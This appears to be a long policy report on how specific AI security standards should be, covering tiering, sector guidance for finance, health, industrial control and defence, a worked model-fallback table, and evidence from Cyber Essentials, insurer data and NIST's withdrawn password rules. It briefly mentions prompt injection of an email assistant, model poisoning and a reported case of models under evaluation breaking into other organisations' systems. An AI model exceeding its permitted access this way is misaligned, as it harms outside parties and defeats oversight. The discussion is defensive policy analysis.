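Companies will still arrange their systems to stay below a boundary, but if the boundary is well placed, doing so can reduce risk. A company that removes its agent's payment rights to avoid Tier 3 also removes the main risk, and one that keeps the daily limit at $9,900 to avoid an outside assessment at least limits the loss. The table adds the daily limits of all a company's agents together because, if each agent were counted separately, a company could run ten agents at $9,900 each, stay below the boundary and still risk $99,000 a day.

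Another reply is to put doubtful cases in the higher tier until someone shows that they belong lower. RAND mentions this option for unassessed models that might be risky. Anthropic did something similar when it applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it. If a model turns out to be harmless, the company will have paid for unnecessary controls, and a small company might pay for months of them while it waits for an assessment. But this expense gives companies a reason to get the assessment done.

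Someone other than the company can also check the choice. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared four possible arrangements for advanced AI. It rates self-regulation lowest for both security and likely compliance. It rates government-enforced standards highest on both, but also most burdensome for industry. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since none of the arrangements has been running for AI long enough to measure.

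In the government-enforced version, a company would register and assess its model, and the model would get a tier based on its risk. Officials would then review the company's security plan and inspect its facilities. They could fine the company or suspend its operations, and employees could report false claims. A company could still understate the model's risk at the start, but it would have to maintain that claim during an inspection.

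Mitch and colleagues also describe an arrangement that would give companies a reason to aim for a higher security level. An AI developer would need authorisation to sell to the US government, and more sensitive work would require a higher level of authorisation. A developer that chose a low level would lose access to the most sensitive contracts. The arrangement wouldn't affect companies that don't want government customers.

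Outside checks are weakest at SL5, the tier with the highest stakes. Under the draft standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a building complies. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An officer whose employer has spent heavily on the building would be under pressure to approve it.

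Governments are unlikely to inspect every café with an ordering agent, so smaller companies would need cheaper checks. A payment provider could ask for the latest Tier 3 test result before it lets an agent use an account, and an insurer could reject a claim from a company that had declared the wrong tier. Companies already choose how much security to have, usually without telling anyone. If they had to declare a tier in writing, a customer who lost money to an agent could compare the declaration with what the agent was able to do.

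## What would sector-specific guidance have to contain?

A hospital, a bank and a power plant could place their AI systems in the same tier and still need different rules. Suppose each one's model starts giving wrong answers. The bank can stop using it, refuse some payments and compensate customers later. At the hospital, compensation can't undo the harm to a patient whose worsening condition nobody noticed. The power plant may be safest if it keeps running without the model, because a sudden shutdown could leave a town without electricity.

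A general standard has to cover all three, so it can't specify the safe response. People who write for one sector can, because they know which harm matters most, how long the service can be down and what the systems usually look like. They can also add AI to existing inspections and specify who must be told about an incident and how soon. Since 2022, US banks have had to tell their main federal regulator within 36 hours of recognising a serious computer incident, while US hospitals have up to 60 days to tell patients about a breach of their health records.

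An authority can put such decisions directly into a general catalogue. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* lists NIST's controls for cloud providers and fills in some of the blanks with FedRAMP's own values. A bank or hospital regulator could publish the same kind of list for AI. So far, US guidance for finance, health, industrial control and defence is in places more specific than the general frameworks, but it rarely includes numbers.

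### Finance

In February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's AI RMF for banks, insurers and investment firms. The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes the framework, which more than 100 financial institutions helped to develop. In the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, a senior official says that carrying out the government's AI plan "requires more than aspirational statements".

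The framework has 230 control objectives. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) counts 81 on governing AI, 47 on mapping its risks, 59 on measuring them and 43 on managing them. A bank starts with a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages, depending on how much it relies on AI. Only 21 objectives apply at the first stage, which gives a small bank a manageable place to start, and all 230 apply at the last. But the stage describes the whole institution, so a bank that has used AI only for drafting letters should repeat the questionnaire before it connects an agent to its payment system.

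One objective shows what CRI has added to NIST's text. NIST's outcome reads: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." Under CRI's objective GV-1.1.1, the organisation also builds laws, contracts and sector rules into its policies and operations, which includes

> "verifying ongoing compliance as requirements evolve"

Under CRI's wording, an assessor could pick a rule that changed in March and ask which procedure the bank changed in response. A memo showing that the bank's lawyers had read the rule might be enough to satisfy NIST's wording. However, CRI gives no deadline for changing the procedure.

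Other objectives add less. Braswell (2026), in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, summarises Manage 3.1.5 as follows: the organisation

> "monitors AI risks associated with third-party resources, including monitoring contracts and contract compliance"

NIST's MANAGE 3.1 already covers regular monitoring of third-party risks. CRI's version mentions contracts, but a bank could read its supplier's contract once a year without noticing that the supplier had replaced the model.

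The framework gives better guidance on how to prove that an objective has been met. A reference guide of more than 400 pages gives five example controls for each objective, 1,150 in all, and four examples of evidence. A bank's engineers could adapt these instead of inventing everything themselves. KPMG warns that the examples are illustrative and don't guarantee that an auditor or regulator will be satisfied. KPMG helped write the framework and sells help with adopting it, so it benefits if banks find the examples useful but insufficient.

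Accounts of the framework differ on whether it specifies who has to act. Mushahwar and Rippe (2026), in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, say that many controls correspond to particular system behaviours, assigned owners and evidence. KPMG says that CRI doesn't give instructions for particular roles. Both can be right if a control requires the bank to name an owner but lets it choose the person. According to Mushahwar and Rippe, the bank also sets its own threshold, in proportion to the risk, for how well it must be able to explain a model's decisions.

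Nobody enforces the framework directly. Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026) reports that the Treasury wanted to establish a base for AI use "instead of strict requirements", and Braswell confirms that adoption isn't mandatory. Mushahwar and Rippe, who advise companies on such matters, expect bank examiners to use it anyway. They think federal oversight may be less aggressive for now, but that state regulators look to documents like this one for good practice. Their prediction about examiners is plausible. Examiners already work from spreadsheets of controls, asking who owns each one, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works, and the framework's 230 objectives would fit easily into such a spreadsheet. But there is no pass mark yet, so a bank can't tell whether an examiner would fail it.

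### Health

A regulator has more direct power over AI in medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review many kinds of device before manufacturers can sell them. Since 2023, a manufacturer applying to sell a device that can connect to the internet has also had to show the FDA how it will keep the device secure.

That application must include a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. A general framework might also ask a company for an inventory of its software, but a regulator can reject a device manufacturer's application if the list is missing. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, the manufacturer can check its lists to see which devices contain that library.

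The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity, revised in June 2025, also recommends that manufacturers describe how an attack could hurt many patients at once, for example through a server that sends settings to every infusion pump in a hospital. This recommendation follows from the sector's main harm, which is injury to patients. A manufacturer told only to model threats might just list ways to break into one pump.

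The law is much less specific about repairs. Manufacturers must fix known vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can reasonably justify, and critical ones as soon as possible outside that cycle. The law doesn't set a number of days for either, because a hurried update to a ventilator could do more harm than the flaw it removes. But two manufacturers could justify cycles of one month and one year, and a hospital that buys from both would have to find out which cycle each one follows.

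In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance for devices that contain AI. It lists threats such as data poisoning, evasion and model theft, and recommends that manufacturers explain how their security testing addresses the model's risks. It doesn't set a tolerable rate of successful attacks, which is probably wise because most tests that measure such rates have become badly outdated.

The FDA mainly regulates manufacturers, so it can ask how a device behaves when its model fails, but it doesn't decide how many nurses a ward keeps on duty to take over. A chatbot that books appointments generally isn't a medical device, so the FDA doesn't regulate it, although it may be able to read the same patient records as one.

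### Industrial control

Operational technology (OT) is the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre, jointly wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025.

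The agencies could assume a typical architecture. Engineers commonly divide an industrial site into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to the company's business network at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models usually work at levels 0 to 3, where they might spot a failing bearing, while language models usually work at levels 4 and 5. CISA therefore recommends that the plant push data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network. If an attacker hijacks a language model in the head office, the model has no permanent connection to the pumps. A general standard couldn't give this advice to everyone, since most organisations have no control network.

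CISA is also unusually direct about what kind of model to use. In its view, language models

> "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments"

The general frameworks rarely prohibit using a particular type of model for a particular type of decision. An inspector could check a ban on using language model output in a plant's emergency shutdown system by tracing where the system's inputs come from.

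The guidance is much vaguer about when to stop using a model. Operators should

> "identify and deploy thresholds for defaulting back to non-AI systems in OT"

CISA doesn't suggest a threshold or a method for choosing one, beyond saying that outputs might fall below the operator's own standards for performance and safety. Plants vary too much for a single number to be useful, but the agencies could have given a worked example, as they did for deciding whether to buy an AI system.

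In that example, a company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Data collection may not push network use above 80 percent of capacity, and the company hopes to reduce downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. It also wants false alarms to be "rare" but gives no figure. Elsewhere CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults, which shows why a figure matters. Suppose a company has 200 generators and four are about to fail. A model that catches all four but wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy ones will raise about 14 alarms, ten of them false, and maintenance crews might soon start ignoring it.

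The agencies state that the guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing duties, so an electricity company still answers to its grid regulator under the ordinary security rules. CISA also notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems, but it refers readers to several of them, including ETSI's baseline requirements, so a plant engineer has to work out which provisions make sense for a turbine.

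### Defence

The US defence department can write security requirements into its contracts, so its guidance could become the most binding for suppliers. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security.

Section 1512 orders a department-wide policy on the security of AI. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives a deadline of 180 days, which fell on 16 June 2026, and says the policy must cover the whole life of a system, industry standards and staff training. According to the website Legis1, Congress also named risks for the policy to address, including

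> "data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts, and unauthorized access"

This is more specific than NIST's MEASURE 2.7, which covers evaluating security and resilience in general. The mention of counterfeit parts reflects the sector, because a foreign intelligence service might well tamper with a chip bound for a military base, while a retailer has little reason to worry about such tampering.

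Section 1513 orders a framework for the AI that the department buys. In the wording quoted by Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025), it concerns the implementation of

> "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices"

A contractor can't act on this yet, because Congress has left the department to choose the standards. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that the department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements.

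AGORA classes the section as applying mainly to government, while Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* presents it as imposing requirements on contractors. Both descriptions fit, because the department will write the framework and contractors will have to follow it. The article's title refers to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defence contractors must show that they meet security requirements before they can win certain contracts. If the new framework works similarly, a contractor that fell short could lose business, a stronger incentive than anything in the Treasury's or CISA's documents.

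AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* lists 31 August 2026 as the due date for a report on threats and security measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) dates from 7 April, too early to record whether the department met either deadline. The House Armed Services Committee's published proposals for the following year's act include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the department. That would settle who must be told, but contractors can't rely on it until Congress passes it.

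### One fallback rule in three places

If a model's output can no longer be trusted, because of an attack or a malfunction, the organisation needs to stop relying on the model and move to a safe state. The general control *AAT-15.2* from myctrl.tools calls for mechanisms to define the criteria and the responsible people for "superseding, disengaging or deactivating" an AI system that isn't working as intended, but it doesn't specify the criteria or the people itself.

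A sector's regulator can go a little further. Indusface's *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control* describes draft guidance that the Reserve Bank of India released on 24 June. Banks would need a way to override or shut down a model and a plan for carrying on without it, such as manual work or a backup system. The plan matters because a bank that can switch off its fraud model may still have no way to check payments afterwards.

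The table applies one rule to three systems. A hospital's model reads patients' vital signs and warns nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A bank's model screens card payments for fraud. A power plant's model adjusts a boiler's fuel and air to save fuel. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any of the documents above.

| Parameter | Hospital | Bank | Power plant |
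| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal to stop trusting the model | No new scores for 15 minutes, or half or double the usual number of warnings in 12 hours | No answer within 200 milliseconds, or an unusual share of payments blocked over 10 minutes | No new setting for 2 seconds, a setting outside the safe range, or a 5°C disagreement with a separate sensor |
| Time to switch | 5 minutes to alert every nurse on the ward | At once for a payment with no answer; 1 minute for all payments | 1 second, automatically |
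| Safe state | Nurses score every patient by hand every 2 hours | Fixed rules decide; a person reviews payments above $2,000 | An ordinary controller runs the boiler at fixed settings |
| How long it can last | 12 hours, then extra staff | 24 hours, with 10 reviewers on duty | Indefinitely, at the cost of more fuel |
| Who allows the model back | The head of clinical systems, after comparing its scores with nurses' scores for 50 patients | The head of fraud, after it has rescored the payments it missed | The shift supervisor, after 24 hours in which it only makes suggestions |
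| Test | Every 3 months, disconnect the model on one ward. Any patient not scored within 2 hours of the alert is a failure | Every month, disconnect it in a test copy. Any payment above $2,000 that skips review is a failure | Every month, disconnect it on a simulator. A switch that takes more than 1 second is a failure |

The switching times differ mainly because harm develops at different speeds. Conditions in a boiler can become dangerous before an operator has read the alarm, so ordinary software has to make the switch. CISA similarly warns that problems with AI in direct control of equipment can escalate before anyone notices. In the hospital, a patient could go up to 2 hours and 20 minutes without a score, because it could take 15 minutes to detect the failure, 5 to alert the nurses and 2 hours for them to reach the last patient. Doctors would have to decide whether that is acceptable.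 If it isn't, speeding up the nurses' rounds would shorten the gap much more than detecting the failure sooner.

Staffing limits what the safe state can be. If a ward has 24 patients and each check takes five minutes, one nurse will do nothing else for as long as the model is off. If 200 payments an hour exceed $2,000 at the bank and each review takes three minutes, the bank needs ten reviewers. If it lowered the limit to $500 and had to review 1,000 payments an hour, it would need 50. A sector standard could reasonably require each organisation to do this calculation and keep the result, even though their answers will differ.

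The consequences of a false alarm affect how sensitive the signal should be. When the power plant switches away from the model by mistake, it burns a little extra fuel, so its engineers can set a tight limit such as 5°C. A mistaken switch at the hospital takes a nurse away from other patients. If that happened twice a week, staff would probably start to ignore the alert, so the hospital needs a looser limit or a second check before it acts.

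An attacker may also want the organisation to fall back. A fraudster who knows the bank's fixed rules could overload the model until those rules take over, then send payments just below $2,000. The bank should therefore make its fallback stricter than normal operation, perhaps with a lower daily limit on each card, even though this will annoy some honest customers. At the power plant, an attacker who falsifies the sensor that the model reads may make the model's settings look reasonable, so the comparison needs a sensor that the model doesn't use. The hospital has to plan for ransomware, which could disable the patient records along with the model, in which case the nurses would need paper forms.

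The drills also keep people in practice. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, and suggests training them to check the AI's outputs with other instruments or their own senses. A nurse who hasn't scored a patient by hand for two years may take ten minutes to do it, and the ward would then need two nurses.

None of these signals would reveal a model whose errors look plausible. If an attacker poisoned the hospital's model so that it missed one patient in 20, the number of warnings would hardly change and ward staff would keep trusting it. The hospital would need another control, such as testing each new version on the same set of past patients' records before it goes live.

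### Suppliers that serve several sectors

Sector rules also create work, much of it for suppliers. Suppose one company sells software to a hospital, a bank, a power plant and the defence department. Each customer asks for 200 pieces of evidence, 120 of which are the same for all four, and each piece takes two hours to prepare. Preparing the evidence separately for each customer would take 1,600 hours, but only 880 if all four accepted the 120 shared pieces in a common form. A large supplier can spare the extra 720 hours, but a small one might stop selling to one of the sectors, leaving customers there with fewer products to choose from.

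Readers from different fields may also understand the same word differently. In CISA's guidance, "safety" on its own always means physical safety. AI developers often use the word for whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a supplier that advertises a "safety-tested" model could easily mislead a plant engineer without intending to. Similarly, "control" means a safeguard to an auditor and operating a machine to the engineer. The Treasury released a lexicon of AI terms with its framework, and American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that inconsistent terms had confused banks. A shared glossary should help banks, their lawyers and their regulators, but it may not help a supplier whose other customers use a different one.

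A sector can reduce duplication by reusing requirements that companies already follow. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Specific Goals* (2026) takes its goals for general cybersecurity entirely from CRI's existing profile for financial firms. It links them to CISA's goals for all critical industries and to what regulators expect under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers how financial firms protect customers' information. A bank that already uses the profile should have little new to write.

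Between sectors, suppliers mostly rely on crosswalks, which are tables that match the requirements in one document to those in another. Some crosswalks only state that two requirements are related. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which matches NIST's AI RMF to the publisher's own catalogue, also records how each pair overlaps and how strong the match is. For example, it lists one part of NIST's GOVERN function as a subset of a control on AI governance, with a strength of 10. The same part only "intersects with" two other controls, each with a strength of 8. A supplier can reuse its evidence with some confidence for the first pair and knows to look for gaps in the others.

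Even a strong match can leave out detail. NIST's companion document on generative AI suggests a plan for periodically testing whether a highly capable model could misuse knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. The Secure Controls Framework matches this, with a strength of 10, to a control under which "mechanisms exist" for testing AI systems' security, resilience and compliance. That control is broad enough to include these tests, but a supplier could satisfy it with different ones, then use the crosswalk to claim that it had covered NIST's suggestion. A buyer who wanted the tests NIST describes would have to ask for them specifically.

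The right crosswalk also depends on who is using it. FSI-CopilotGov's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework Crosswalk* is for financial firms that use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Not every NIST outcome has a direct match in the crosswalk. Copilot is a third-party service, so its customers address some of the model development outcomes through their checks on suppliers. A bank that had trained its own model would need to fill in the rows for those outcomes before using the same table.

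Crosswalks therefore help a supplier see which evidence it may be able to reuse. They don't oblige an FDA reviewer to accept a test a bank has accepted, and they rarely compare the numbers each customer has chosen. For the fallback rule, the supplier could build one switch that works within a second and demonstrate it to all three customers, but the hospital would still have to run its own drill to find out whether the ward has a nurse free to take over.

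## Do more specific requirements make systems more secure?

The best evidence would come from a study that counted successful attacks on companies following a detailed AI security standard and on similar companies following a vague one. As of 4 December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study, or even one that tests whether any AI security standard reduces incidents. That conclusion is based on a narrow search of preprints released since 2025, so an older or less visible study may exist.

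*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the work closest to this question, compares AI vendors' policies for accepting reports of security flaws with 320 incidents involving 47 vendors. This comparison can show whether the policies cover the kinds of problem that occur, but not whether vendors with better policies have fewer such problems.

Better incident data would help. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), people enter cases by hand into the main public databases of AI incidents, in one database mostly from media reports, and there is no standard way to judge an incident's severity or root cause. A researcher counting how many of the 320 incidents a certain control would have stopped would often have to guess. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts gave incident reporting an importance score of 32.5, almost the same as a risk management framework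 for AI agents (33.1).

Conventional security has had certificates and insurance claims for long enough to offer some evidence, though nearly all of it is about ordinary networks.

### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched the Cyber Essentials certificate in June 2014 to protect organisations against common, unsophisticated attacks from the internet. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malicious software and security updates. For the basic certificate, a company assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester also examines a sample of its systems.

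The strongest arguments for Cyber Essentials rely on insurance data. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the official evaluation, cites data from 2022 in which certified organisations made 80 percent fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the difference at 92 percent. The government repeated that figure in a February 2026 campaign, describing it as "proving it works".

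Fewer insurance claims among certified companies don't prove that certification makes companies more secure, because careful companies are more likely to get certified. Suppose that each year careful companies make 1 claim per 1,000 companies and careless ones make 10. If 90 percent of certified companies are careful, but only 10 percent of the others are, certified companies would make 1.9 claims per 1,000 and the others 9.1. Certified companies would therefore make claims at a 79 percent lower rate even if certification had no effect.

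Certified organisations are unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. But some of the ways they differ from other organisations could make the scheme look worse than it is. About 31 percent of large UK businesses had a certificate, compared with 0.2 percent of those with fewer than ten staff, and large businesses tend to make more claims. Of the users Pye Tait Consulting surveyed, 35 percent first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, so not all of them sought certification out of a special interest in security. The controls probably prevent some attacks, but the claims data can't show how many.

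Evidence from one company avoids part of this problem. St James's Place made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory across its network of partner firms, so the careless ones had to take part too. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* quotes the company as reporting around 80 percent fewer security incidents. This is encouraging, but the figure comes from the company itself, and IASME runs the scheme. The company may well have been improving other things at the same time.

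The official evaluation of the scheme doesn't measure attacks. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, and interviewed 33 of the users. It asked mostly for opinions because measuring the same organisations before and after certification would have taken at least a year longer, and because it expected attacks to be too rare and too often hidden to count reliably.

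Of the users, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. This is weak evidence, because organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security, and Pye Tait Consulting suspects overconfidence. Certification bodies also passed the survey on to their own customers, and the keener ones may have been more likely to respond. Only 8 percent of users had noticed fewer incidents at their suppliers since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers, and 57 percent found it too hard to tell.

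Of the 53 organisations in the survey that had a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 but none for Cyber Essentials, 42 percent said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. So an organisation can pass an audit of how it manages security and still lack basic safeguards that a more specific scheme would require. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 55 percent, and some of the organisations with missing controls may have had good substitutes for them.

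### Which controls go with fewer claims

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed research on how well individual controls work. Both are affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data they use. They found 18 studies of real organisations or accounts, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, with 128 measurements of how a control related to attacks or losses. The most effective measure in their review was reducing the number of ways into a network, for example by closing unneeded connections. Installing security updates quickly came second.

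Woods and Seymour left out an often-quoted study of Cyber Essentials because it used imaginary companies. Its researchers picked 200 known software flaws at random and judged that the scheme's controls would at least partly deal with 98.5 percent of the 137 that could affect those companies. Woods and Seymour expect the real figure to be much lower. The study assumed that companies install updates on time, which many don't. Attackers also don't choose flaws at random, and they exploit only about 5 percent of known flaws.

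Insurers can compare what companies say about their controls with what happens to them. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker matched its customers' security questionnaires with a year of claims and reported incidents, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it calculated a ratio:

> signal strength = chance of an incident without the control ÷ chance of an incident with it

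A value of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools that enforce secure settings and restore them if they change | 5.58 | 96% |
| A tool that manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| A target of repairing high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Practice phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
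| A target of repairing critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

The ratios are less informative than they look. Only 4 percent of companies lacked the tools in the first row, and a company that doesn't do something nearly everyone else does may be careless in other ways too. The ratios also show a larger difference for the target on less urgent flaws than for the one on critical flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. A company that repairs even less urgent flaws within a week probably has an unusually good security team, and the ratio reflects everything else that team does.

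For companies that required multifactor login on all administrator accounts, the ratio was 0.85, meaning they had slightly more incidents than companies that didn't. Companies that expect to be targets may be quicker to adopt it, and a second login factor is unlikely to attract attackers. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistics like these can produce spurious results about security.

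Studies of individual accounts show much larger benefits. In research that Woods and Seymour reviewed, multifactor login made Microsoft accounts 99 percent less likely to be taken over. Companies may lose much of this benefit by exempting some accounts. In the Marsh McLennan data, companies that required multifactor login for all of remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data had a ratio of 1.44, better than the ratio for any of the three alone.

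This suggests that a requirement needs to specify which components it covers. A later study by the same company, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (Marsh, 2025), supports this. It found that each 25 percent increase in the share of laptops and workstations running software that detects attacks was associated with a further 10 percent drop in the likelihood of a breach. A company that covers a quarter of its machines and one that covers them all would both meet a requirement to "use detection software".

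But the same study shows how a precise rule could require the wrong thing. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the quality of staff training seemed to matter more than its frequency. Training sessions are easy for an auditor to count, so a committee might require four a year, even though up-to-date content would do more good.

Woods and Seymour go further. They think policies that "mandate specific controls are unlikely to result in risk reduction", because results depend more on how a company implements a control than on whether it has one. Their evidence is a good reason not to require a control without saying how to implement it. It is less convincing against requirements that also specify coverage, timing and a test, since these are details of implementation. None of this research compares detailed wording with general wording, so it can't show which makes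 systems more secure.

It also barely covers attacks that work only on AI. Woods and Seymour note that none of the controls they reviewed would stop someone from impersonating a company's director with a deepfake, because the attacker doesn't need to enter the company's network. The shop's email assistant has a similar weakness. Quick updates protect the server it runs on, but they don't stop it from following instructions in a customer's email.

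### The password rules that NIST withdrew

Some of the best-known precise security rules turned out to be harmful. For years, companies required passwords to contain capitals, numbers and symbols, and made staff change them regularly, often every 90 days. Both rules were easy to audit because an assessor could read the settings off a screen.

The password rules are influential largely because of SP 800-63, a guideline that NIST (2004) announced in August 2004. Sophos News (2017) traces them to the guideline's eight-page appendix on choosing passwords, which it calls "oft-mangled", so some companies may have enforced stricter versions than NIST intended.

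| Date | What NIST did |
| --- | --- |
| 2004 | Published the guideline with the appendix on passwords |
| 2017 | Issued a major revision, under which organisations "should not" require a mix of character types |
| December 2022 and August 2024 | Published drafts of the next revision |
| July 2025 | Changed the wording to "shall not", and banned routine password changes as well |

The original advice to require a mix of character types would work better if people chose passwords at random. An attacker who has to guess a random password of eight lowercase letters faces about 209 billion possibilities, and about 29,000 times as many if each character can be any of the 94 letters, digits and symbols on a standard keyboard. But people don't choose at random. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* gives the example of someone who would have chosen "password". If a website requires a capital and a number,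 this person will probably choose "Password1", or "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol, and an attacker can try those first.

Once researchers had large collections of stolen passwords to study, NIST says, they found that the rules helped less than people had thought and made passwords much harder to use and remember. *NIST proposes barring some of the most nonsensical password rules* (2024) explains that people who must invent a new password every one to three months tend to choose weaker ones that they can remember. Bill Burr, who helped write the guideline, said in 2017 that he regretted parts of his advice because it "drives people bananas" and they still choose bad passwords.

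NIST took 13 years to advise against the character rules and another eight to ban them. By then the mistake had spread, because other organisations borrow NIST's wording. Rolling Thunder Security lists the payment card standard and guidance on US health privacy law among the documents that refer to the guideline or reuse its language. A company that had concluded that forced password changes were harmful could still have failed an audit for dropping them.

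NIST's old password rules are the strongest historical argument against precise rules, because a vague one such as "use strong passwords" would have let companies adapt sooner. Yet NIST replaced them with rules that are at least as specific, but based on what people and attackers actually do. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require at least 15 characters for a password used on its own and at least eight for one used with a second login factor. The service must also reject passwords on a list of common or stolen ones, limit the number of wrong guesses, and force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

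Some of the earlier examples require AI agents' credentials to be replaced every 30 days. The main objection to regular password changes doesn't apply here, because software can generate a new random credential each time and nobody has to remember it. A shorter lifetime also gives a thief less time to use a stolen credential. But if an employee has to replace 200 credentials by hand every month, mistakes and shortcuts become likely, so replacement should be automatic.

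### Working to the checklist

Defenders of general rules also worry that people will do only what a checklist requires. One payment-card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often delay repairs until shortly before an inspection. This shows that inspections affect when companies do the work, but not that the same companies would have been safer without a checklist.

The survey by Pye Tait Consulting, however, offers some evidence that checklists don't usually make people stop at the minimum. Of the Cyber Essentials users, 76 percent said they had gone beyond the required controls, for example by hiring testers to attack their systems or working towards ISO/IEC 27001. Some of them would no doubt have done so anyway, and respondents may exaggerate their efforts.

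Insurers' requirements could provide a better test. Marsh McLennan says some of the controls it studied have become a minimum requirement for cyber insurance, and the Geneva Association (2026) cites evidence that insurers influence their customers' security. A company that installs multifactor login only to get a policy has a reason to do just enough to answer "yes" when the insurer asks about it. If such companies have more incidents than those that adopted it earlier by choice, that could indicate checklist behaviour, although the early adopters were probably more careful to begin with.

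Listing a control also doesn't ensure that it works. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that models under evaluation had broken into other organisations' systems. By the companies' own accounts, the failures mainly involved safeguards already in general catalogues, such as isolating test systems and configuring them correctly. This suggests that developers need better tests of existing controls at least as much as they need new controls for AI, but a few incidents can't show whether a more detailed standard would have prevented them.

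### Making a wrong rule easier to correct

Any committee that writes numbers into a standard will get some of them wrong. The password rules did so much damage partly because they stayed in force long after the evidence was against them. Several features could make a bad rule less harmful.

One option is to put an expiry date on the specific numbers in a requirement. If NIST had given its 2004 advice on passwords a life of three years, it would have had to defend or drop the advice in 2007, 2010, 2013 and 2016. Somebody would at least have had to ask for evidence each time. Only the number should expire, because it would be risky to let a whole requirement lapse when a committee missed a meeting. For example, the duty to replace agents' credentials could continue while the 30-day limit became a recommendation until the committee had reviewed it. The managers of Cyber Essentials do something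 milder by reviewing its controls on a rolling 12-month cycle.

A standard can also accept compensating controls, like the substitutes NIST allows. Under such a provision, a company could have stopped forcing password changes in 2012 if it blocked common passwords and limited wrong guesses. A company might offer a weak substitute because it is cheap, so the substitute should have to pass the same test as the original control or an equally hard one. The standards body should also collect requests for exceptions, because a rule probably needs to change if half of all companies ask for an exception to it.

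Numbers and lists that are likely to change can go in a separate document. NIST took almost four years to finish the 2025 revision of its identity guidelines and dealt with nearly 6,000 comments. That is far too slow for a value that may be wrong next month, so the guidelines leave some values to other publications. For example, one kind of login code needs extra protections if it is weaker than the minimum in the "latest revision" of another NIST document. That minimum was 112 bits when the guidelines came out, and NIST can raise it without revising the guidelines themselves.

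Woods and Seymour, for example, call it naive to require companies to repair every software flaw within a set number of days, because attackers never use about 95 percent of them. A deadline only for severe flaws would be better, but the usual severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and a standard could require companies to repair anything on it within, say, 14 days. The deadline would stay fixed while the list changed to reflect new attacks. The employer with the hiring system described earlier could then start with a flaw rated 7.5 for severity that criminals are using, and wait until the next scheduled update to repair one rated 9.1 that nobody has exploited. The standard would still need a separate rule for flaws too new to be on the list.

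NIST's guidelines also have a status between allowed and forbidden. They classify login codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", so a service may use them but must offer users an alternative. NIST says it may change this status as threats develop. An AI standard could similarly restrict a defence that researchers have begun to break, to give companies time to replace it before a ban.

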